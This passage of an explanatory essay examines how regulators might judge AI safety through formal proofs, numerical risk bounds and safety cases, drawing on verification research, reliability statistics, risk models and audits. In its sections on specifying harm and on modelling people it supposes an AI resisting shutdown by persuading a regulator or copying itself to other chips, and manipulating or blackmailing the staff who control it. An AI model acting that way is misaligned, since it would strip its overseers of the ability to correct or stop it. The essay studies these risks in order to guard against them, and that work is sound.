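Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how much has been verified, since a task on a large network may allow only one pixel to change. Architecture also matters. The competition's two pure image transformers, which belong to the same family as today's language models, are tiny. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the resulting models recognise only about 60% of images correctly.

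Most of the image tasks concern *local robustness*, meaning that the answer stays the same for every input very close to a given example. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a substantially different photograph. The power-network task is closer to the electricity agent because it checks physical limits, but its designers acknowledge that the variations in demand they test do not exactly match physical laws.

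Verification tools can fail even on small problems. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the competition's eventual winner left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after up to 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers do not yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, although they hope to. Accepting a positive result therefore often means trusting a large and possibly faulty program, which falls short of the proof standard. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

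Rounding may also prevent a proof from holding for the system as it runs on a computer. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations, and the result can vary with the software and the order of operations. The organisers had to write special rules for borderline cases in which a tool and their reference software disagreed.

The largest result here for language models concerns GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied its method to the full 124-million-parameter version and tried to show that the predicted next word would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. At a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases in its headline setting, but some certificates in the experiments were unsound. Raising the factor to 2 removed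 the unsound certificates among the 450 cases tested and reduced the share certified to 40%. This is good experimental evidence for the method, but no proof supports the factor itself. Even a perfect certificate would show only that these tiny changes would not alter the next word, which could still be harmful.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main formal tools still apply only to small networks, though it predicts that they will be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even then, a regulator would have proof of only a few narrow properties and would have to decide how those properties relate to safety.

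### Safeguarded AI

Since mid-2024 a British programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has tried to make mathematical guarantees practical for much larger systems. It has a budget of £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's founding director. His successor, Ammann, describes the original aim in a programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The programme was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

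ARIA changed that plan as AI advanced. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year. He now expected them to acquire most of the needed skills without ARIA's help. The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later replaced a planned round of projects on physical systems with work on cybersecurity. ARIA says events had disproved its assumption that companies might keep dangerous, dual-use AI away from the public. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

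The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and is building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA has also given £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. These projects include work on code that runs on millions of Android devices and on ways to contain AI agents. Most of this work would protect computers from AI-assisted attackers, whereas the gatekeeper would have controlled the AI itself. ARIA changed course before trying the gatekeeper at scale, so the change isn't evidence that the idea fails technically, but regulators still lack the demonstration that the programme set out to provide.

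Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network in charge of a power grid keeps it stable. The programme aims to use *neural certificates* instead, which are learned functions that act as evidence for a property and are much easier to check than to find. For example, an engineer might look for a function that behaves like stored energy and show that its value always falls as the grid returns to normal. Ammann also points out that as AI takes over the proving, trust in the result depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine with care. A regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system on sale and not another version.

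### Harm is hard to specify

"Never harms anyone" is harder to write in logic than "never sends an unlisted command." Formalizing it would require defining injury, causation and consent, and specifying what an AI doctor should do when every treatment carries a risk. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work on provable safety need not wait for those definitions, because guaranteeing easily specified properties would already prevent a great deal of harm. Their main example is computer security, where one could require that nobody gains access to a machine without valid credentials.

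This is a good reason to start with security, but even short specifications have gaps. A system that admits only users with valid credentials will also admit a thief with a stolen password. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recount that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only on the correct code could have been sound for all of those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

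The same applies to what FLI wanted verified at its top tier. Engineers might well prove that a chip stops when its tokens run out. FLI also wanted proof that a system will never resist being turned off, but a system could resist by persuading the regulator to keep issuing tokens or by copying itself to chips that do not need them. To cover these possibilities, a specification would have to describe people and other computers as well as the chip.

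Someone also has to choose between conflicting interests. A proof can guarantee that a system follows that choice, but it can't help people make it. For example, a grid operator may accept a small risk of a regional blackout to avoid frequent local ones, while a hospital in the affected district may not. Ammann treats this choice as a problem of legitimacy, and ARIA has funded work on how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks.

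### The world may not match the model

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against relying on proof. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that biology, chemistry and much of physics have no complete set of rules that a computer could use. Even with the rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body or the contents of a laboratory. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and Dickson found it puzzling that advocates of verified AI had mostly dismissed them.

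To prove that a sequence made by a DNA synthesiser is safe for humans, somebody would have to model what the sequence does inside a human body. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that scientists do not even know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

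In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepted most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion, because he expects defenders to face much more powerful adversaries within a decade and to have AI that is much better at mathematics. The Putnam results support his prediction about mathematics. They do less to answer Dickson's main complaint, about missing rules and measurements, because even an AI that can prove anything provable cannot deduce the contents of a cell from a model that leaves them out.

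A more modest contract would avoid most of the biology. It would let the synthesiser print a sequence only if an authorised laboratory had signed the order and the sequence was not on a list of known dangers. Engineers could try to prove that the machine obeys this rule. The public would still have to trust that the laboratory was honest and the list complete.

Verified software has a good record in physical machines when the claim is this narrow. Ammann cites a US military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components held up under sustained attack by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The proofs concerned the software's security, so they didn't require modelling the weather or the pilot. The effort of proving grew steeply with the system's size, though AI may now change that. Chip designers make a similar compromise by proving small units correct and testing the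 whole design by simulation.

Hardware can also fail below the level that a model describes. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny electrical component in a chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the component until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not rule this out, because the logical design doesn't include the component. They propose protected factories, chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, and several independent sensors that check one another. They also want researchers to calculate how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical description. Their paper presents these as challenge problems and does not yet offer solutions.

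Engineers can also prepare for the model being wrong. Ammann describes systems in which a monitor compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two diverge. In the electricity network, a line running hotter than predicted might trigger the switch to the backup. The company would have to prove that the combined system is safe and that the backup can act in time. This helps against slow errors that a sensor can detect, but less against a sudden failure or one that nobody thought to measure.

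People are even harder to model, partly because they can change the rules. An attacker who cannot get a command past the filter may persuade an engineer to add it to the list of allowed commands. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail the staff who control nuclear weapons. They would put the launch rules into hardware so that no small group could break them. But their meta-contracts allow authorised people to change the rules, for example by voting, and voters can be persuaded too. Removing that power would make the system more secure, but society would then be unable to correct a bad specification.

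### Undecidability does not rule out systems built for proof

Some critics argue that guarantees of safety are logically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The electricity example shows why. Suppose a tester could take any program and determine whether it would ever send an unlisted command. We could then give it a program that first runs some other calculation, P, which sends no commands, and then sends an unlisted one. This program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so the tester's answer would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, so no such tester can exist.

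The proof standard allows the regulator to reject any program that arrives without a valid proof, including some that are safe, so it does not need a test that correctly classifies every program. The developer can also choose a design that is easy to prove things about. Verifying the filter takes two lines, whatever stands behind it, although no algorithm could decide the same question for every program that might replace the filter. Rice's theorem is therefore an argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because a regulator can check proofs but cannot, in general, determine the safety of whatever program arrives.

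The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. An agent that receives just 300 yes-or-no readings can face 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifying neural networks is difficult for the same reason. Ladner and colleagues describe one task that turns logic puzzles into small networks, so that verifying a network solves its puzzle. Known methods take exponentially long on the hardest of these puzzles.

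A developer's failure to prove that a system is safe doesn't show that it is unsafe, because the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to store. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Their inference is correct for a finite machine, since checking every state would itself be a proof, but it doesn't guarantee a proof short enough to write down. A regulator applying the proof standard would have to refuse a system without a written proof, whether the system had a flaw or was safe.

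## What would a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe require?

A developer that cannot prove its system safe may still be able to show that a disaster is very unlikely. The bound standard accepts this if the developer can justify a number. But "the risk is below 1 in 10,000" is only part of a claim. For the electricity agent, a complete one might read:

With 95% confidence, the agent's chance of blacking out more than 100,000 homes is below 1 in 10,000 per network per year, as long as the demand, equipment and attacks it meets resemble those in its trials and nobody changes its software.

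A numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe must specify an event, a unit of exposure, a number, a confidence level and the assumptions behind them. If any of the other four is missing, two people can agree on the number and mean different things by it.

A numerical limit should apply to an event defined clearly enough that an observer can tell afterwards whether it happened. A blackout of 100,000 homes is clear enough. FLI's phrase "major harm" still needs a definition, and so does losing control of advanced AI. The "Compton constant" is a proposed name for the probability of that loss of control. Harms also vary in size, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "societal risk curve" that sets a separate yearly limit for each size.

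The unit in which a limit is expressed affects how much risk the public bears. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a failure rate per hour for a system that runs continuously, and a chance of failure per demand for an emergency shut-down system. For aircraft controls, they think a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. With heavy use, even a tiny failure rate can add up to a substantial total. The usual aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A chatbot that fails on one question in a million would fail a thousand times a day if it answered a billion questions a day.

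The chance that an analysis rests on wrong assumptions can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Refining the analysis to reach one in a billion would barely change that total.

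### Counts and beliefs

Some probabilities come from counting past events. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, a figure that a sceptic could check against the records. Nobody can count past catastrophes from advanced AI, so a probability for one expresses how strongly somebody believes it will happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats experts' probabilities as "degrees of belief" that should change with new information, such as a developer's evaluation of a new model.

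A regulator has to check counts and expert beliefs in different ways. For a count, it can ask whether the cases were relevant and whether anyone left out the failures. For a belief, it has to examine the expert's reasons and, where possible, how accurate the expert's earlier predictions were. A submission about a real AI system would probably use both, such as counts of the filter's failures and beliefs about how often a hostile state will attack the network.

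### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, and its chance of failing in each trial is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

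p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such test programmes would have had at least one failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the trials, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for 95% confidence.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per network per year | 3,000 network-years | 100 networks for 30 years |
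| 1 in 10,000 per network per year | 30,000 network-years | 100 networks for 300 years |
| 1 in a million per answer | 3 million answers | Under five minutes of traffic for a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 10,000 aircraft flying without a break for 34 years |

By the same rule, the self-driving car's million miles without a failure give only 63% confidence that its failure rate is at most one per million miles, and 95% confidence that the rate is at most about three per million.

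For minor faults, the chatbot's figure may be easy to reach if somebody can check three million answers. Heavy traffic does not help with a harm so severe that one occurrence in a year would be a catastrophe. Keeping the chance of even one such answer below 1% a year requires an extremely low failure rate per answer, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300 failure-free years of the chatbot's own traffic. A busier chatbot would provide trials faster but would also need a proportionally lower failure rate, so it would still take about 300 years.

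The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that testers notice every failure and that the system does not change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, so the only direct way to regain confidence is another long run without failures. AI developers often replace their models within months, and each time the electricity company installed a new one, it could no longer count most of its 30,000 years of experience. Running many copies at once saves time, but the copies are not independent trials if one attack or design fault could hit them all.

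### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Software engineers worked through these difficulties in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

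Littlewood and Strigini also examined a possible shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each fix. If that trend continued to the required level, finding the last necessary bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. It would take this long, they explain, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

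Littlewood and Strigini then asked what somebody ought to believe after a clean test. A person who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t without failing. If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After one clean year on the network, this person would give the electricity agent only an even chance of another. Most engineers would be far more confident, but because of other things they know, such as how the filter works. Suppose an engineer starts out as confident as if the agent had already run for 10,000 clean years. By the same formula, the engineer would put the next year's risk at 1 in 10,001 before the trial and at 1 in 10,002 after it. The trial would have added almost nothing.

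A developer that relied on its own history instead would fall far short of any safety limit under discussion. If its last ten models caused no catastrophe and nothing else is known about them, a similar formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the new model resembles the old ones, and developers build new models to be more capable.

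These results don't rule out every numerical limit. A large operator could perhaps test the electricity agent against a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. Simulation may also help. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day met even their strictest target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second. But a simulated electricity network is a world model, and the regulator would learn little from a billion failure-free runs about a kind of storm that the simulator leaves out.

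### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers who cannot test a whole system for long enough can test its parts and combine the results. The usual tool is a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities where several parts must fail together and add them where any one failure is enough. Adding is approximately correct if the failures are rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

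Suppose the electricity agent sends a dangerous command once in ten years. The filter lets through one such command in a hundred, and the network's protective equipment fails to contain one in a hundred of those. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, well below the limit. The company could measure the failure rates of the filter and the protective equipment with a few hundred trials each. Measuring how often the agent sends dangerous commands would take a few decades, or less if the company used several networks. Testing the whole system directly would take 30,000 years.

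This calculation treats the failures as independent. But the agent, the filter and the protective equipment might all rely on the same table of line capacities. If an error in that table makes all three fail once in a thousand years, the true risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. Testing each part separately would probably not reveal the problem.

Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in software. Some designers had separate teams write three versions of a program and used the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together so much more often than independence predicted that they rejected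 the assumption with 99% confidence. Separate teams can make similar errors, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing also can't easily establish independence when failures are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers test for 100 years, see no joint failure, and conclude that the system is about 300 times safer than it is.

AI developers face the same temptation to assume that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several different models to detect malicious inputs, which would multiply the protection if the models failed independently. But models trained on similar text may well miss the same attacks. Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who say this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping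 it evade detection. Estimating these dependencies is laborious, since a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs.

A fault tree also leaves out failures that nobody thought of. This matters more for a general-purpose AI that millions of people use for different tasks than for a pump, which can fail in a limited number of ways. At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, experts warned that many current methods may in effect produce *lower* bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a company choose which danger to tackle first, but a regulator applying the bound standard needs an upper bound.

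### Extrapolating from rare answers

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may still have a small, measurable probability of answering it. Bridges do not allow this kind of measurement. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

The team, mostly at Anthropic, generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output. If p is the highest probability among n requests, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. The team therefore fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of requests and used it to predict the highest probability in a larger sample.

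The method used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, it underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a company looking for weak spots before release, but they fall short as safety limits because the true value would exceed the limit in about a third of cases. A developer could add a margin but would need evidence that the margin was large enough for its own model.

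A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates the chance that at least one of n future requests will be riskier than a chosen level. If a share F of requests is at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 99.99% of requests are at or below the level, 10,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The researchers tested their forecasts on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 original requests. They used one set of paraphrases for estimation and another to stand in for real use.

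Both methods assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. The first assumption holds much better for paraphrases of the same few hundred questions than for requests from the public. Jones and colleagues also restricted their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker who finds the one request in a million that works can send it again and post it online, so the failure rate among typical requests is a poor measure of the danger.

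### Risk models that experts fill in

A harmful answer causes a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it, succeeds and does great damage. Risk modellers try to quantify each of these steps.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine such models of cyberattacks. Each calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked what an attacker could do with a system able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

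The researchers invited 43 security experts to provide estimates, and nine accepted. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because each had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the increase in risk predicted by the human experts could be more than ten times that predicted by the simulated experts.

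The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the loss in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than they had started with. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. An expected loss also isn't a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A loss of $1 billion every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected value, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

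Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, came closer to the form that the bound standard needs. The harm is narrow: an epidemic that begins when one person, or a very small group, deliberately releases an engineered virus. Righetti's model has six parameters:

- how many people there are with each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
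- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti then imagined an AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helped plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%.

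Under a limit of 2% a year, such a system would pass on either central estimate but fail on the upper end of either range. If the law didn't specify a confidence level, the regulator could decide whether the system passed by choosing which figure to use.

### How accurate are the experts?

Jackson and colleagues observe that modellers can check a flood model against records of floods but have no record of AI catastrophes. But researchers can check whether experts correctly predict smaller events that their estimates depend on. Two studies of biological risk did this, with awkward results.

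In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

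Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. It therefore met the condition under which the experts had estimated a fivefold increase in risk.

In the next test, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists were the furthest off,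 with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters said 16%.

The same forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median was the same as the earlier panel's baseline, although o3 had by then met the condition that was expected to raise the risk. The panels and definitions differed somewhat, so this is not a strict contradiction, but it suggests that experts' conditional forecasts are a weak basis for a legal limit.

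When 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. This closer agreement makes the estimates more useful to a regulator, but they could still be wrong.

### Should policy rest on such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

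One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers have millions of drivers to compare. For extinction through AI, people have suggested the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, but neither is much evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can estimate the frequency of large impacts from that of small ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

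That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had money at stake and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

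Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record would not show which forecasters to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the questions were spread evenly across all probabilities, telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. These figures overstate the difficulty because they depend on the mix of questions. If every question were about a one-in-a-million event, several hundred questions would expose the forecaster who never goes below 1%, since he would expect several of the events to happen and almost certainly none would. But skill at predicting other kinds of rare events might not carry over to AI.

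Attackers also make the probability of catastrophe harder to estimate. The contents of a safety report don't affect the chance that a pump fails, but a terrorist may read the report and choose another route. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one likely attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. A bound on deliberate misuse therefore needs an expiry date, or a rule for when the developer must recalculate it.

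Narayanan and Kapoor aim their argument at governments that cite a high probability of extinction to justify restrictions. A numerical limit instead requires the developer to justify a low probability. If nobody can produce a trustworthy number, the developer fails the standard, so Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence could equally support a very strict rule. They would object that such a rule is itself a restriction, and they say that people who want restrictions must justify their estimates. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof, which is not a statistical question.

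One response to their criticism is to bound narrower harms. Righetti could estimate how many people have laboratory training and study past attacks, and Active Site could run a trial. Nothing similar is possible for "extinction by 2100". But narrow bounds do not easily combine into a general one. If a developer shows that each of twenty dangers has a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000, the total could still approach 1 in 500, before counting any danger missing from the list.

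Regulators could also ask for ranges and for several independent models. Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where combining models gives better-calibrated predictions. Even if two models give different estimates of a risk, both may show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues suggest, however, that regulators may need cautious assumptions and upper-end estimates to enforce a limit. When ranges are as wide as those for biological attacks, this could lead regulators to refuse many safe systems.

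The remaining reply is that a regulator that refuses to use a number still acts as if it had one. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If those are the only considerations, allowing the system makes sense only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. A regulator that calls the risk "negligible" still makes that judgement, but the judgement is harder to challenge because readers take the word to mean very different things.

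Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to choose policies that do good whether the risk is large or tiny. Better screening of DNA orders might be one. Licensing a particular system is harder to decide this way, because approval may be right at one level of risk and wrong at another. The regulator in the example would still need evidence of whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000. For the largest harms, that evidence so far is mainly expert judgement.

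## What must a developer show to demonstrate safety without a proof or a number?

When nobody can supply a proof or a trustworthy number, a regulator can still use the demonstration standard and ask the developer to explain, with evidence, why its system is safe enough. A lax version may only require the developer to pass a fixed set of tests, while stricter versions may also require it to let outsiders inspect its work or to argue in writing that all the evidence together is sufficient.

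### Set tests, audits and safety cases

Set tests are the easiest to administer. For the electricity agent, a regulator might publish 500 simulated storms and require the agent to prevent a blackout in all of them. Anyone with the same simulator could repeat the tests, and the regulator could use them to compare rival products. However, a company that knows the storms in advance can tune its agent to them, and the tests cover only the dangers that the regulator thought of. Even for storms of the same kind, passing all 500 tests would show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in less than about 0.6% of such storms.

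An audit brings in an outsider who can choose what to examine. The auditor might read the agent's error logs, interview the operators and devise storms that the company has never seen. How much this adds depends on the terms. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked solely from the company's report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. A review on these terms can find gaps in an argument, but it is unlikely to catch a false statement about what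 happened inside the company, because the reviewers have no other records to compare it with. The reviewers expect different terms in future, and OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

In a safety case, the developer must explain why its tests and audits are enough to show that the system is safe. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following an inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and a scope that states which system and setting the case covers. A careful developer also lists any remaining doubts.

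### A short safety case for the electricity agent

Suppose the company claims, "For the next twelve months, version 3 of the agent is safe enough to run this network without a person approving each command, as long as demand stays below last winter's peak." It might support the claim as follows (the figures are invented).

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is relevant | Remaining doubt |
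|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved commands reach the switches | The proof about the filter, and an inspection of the wiring | The inspector found no other route from the agent to the switches | Somebody could add a harmful command to the approved list |
| Approved commands rarely overload a line | Six months beside operators, who overruled 12 of 40,000 commands | The trial included the busiest season | The winter was mild |
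| An overload stays local | Twenty drills in which protective equipment isolated the fault | The drills used the installed equipment at full load | The filter and the equipment rely on the same table of line capacities |
| Operators can take over in time | Fifty drills, with a slowest handover of 70 seconds | In simulation, faults took at least four minutes to spread | Staff knew that a trial was under way |

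The regulator can now dispute each step separately. It might accept the 40,000 commands as a fair sample for ordinary weather but require human approval during hard frosts. It might ask an independent surveyor to check the shared table of line capacities. The regulator's approval would lapse if the company installed version 4.

The main claim can be false even if all four supporting claims are true. For example, none of them covers an attacker who feeds the agent false readings. The company must therefore also argue that its list of dangers is complete enough, and people who know the network well have to judge that argument largely from experience.

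### Four kinds of argument about AI

The electricity company relies mostly on barriers around its agent. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors compared this approach with others in *Safety Cases* (2024), which sorts the arguments open to AI developers into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause the disaster even if it, or its user, tried.
- Control: the system might try, but safeguards would stop it.
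- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the disaster but reliably will not.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust have judged the system safe.

An inability argument is the simplest to support with tests. In a 2024 template for making such arguments about cyberattacks, Arthur Goemans and colleagues had the developer identify how a model might help an attacker, turn the important steps into test tasks, and show that the model fails them even when skilled testers try hard to bring out its abilities. The argument no longer holds once a model succeeds at these tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each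 step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra is incapable of serious cyberattacks and has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

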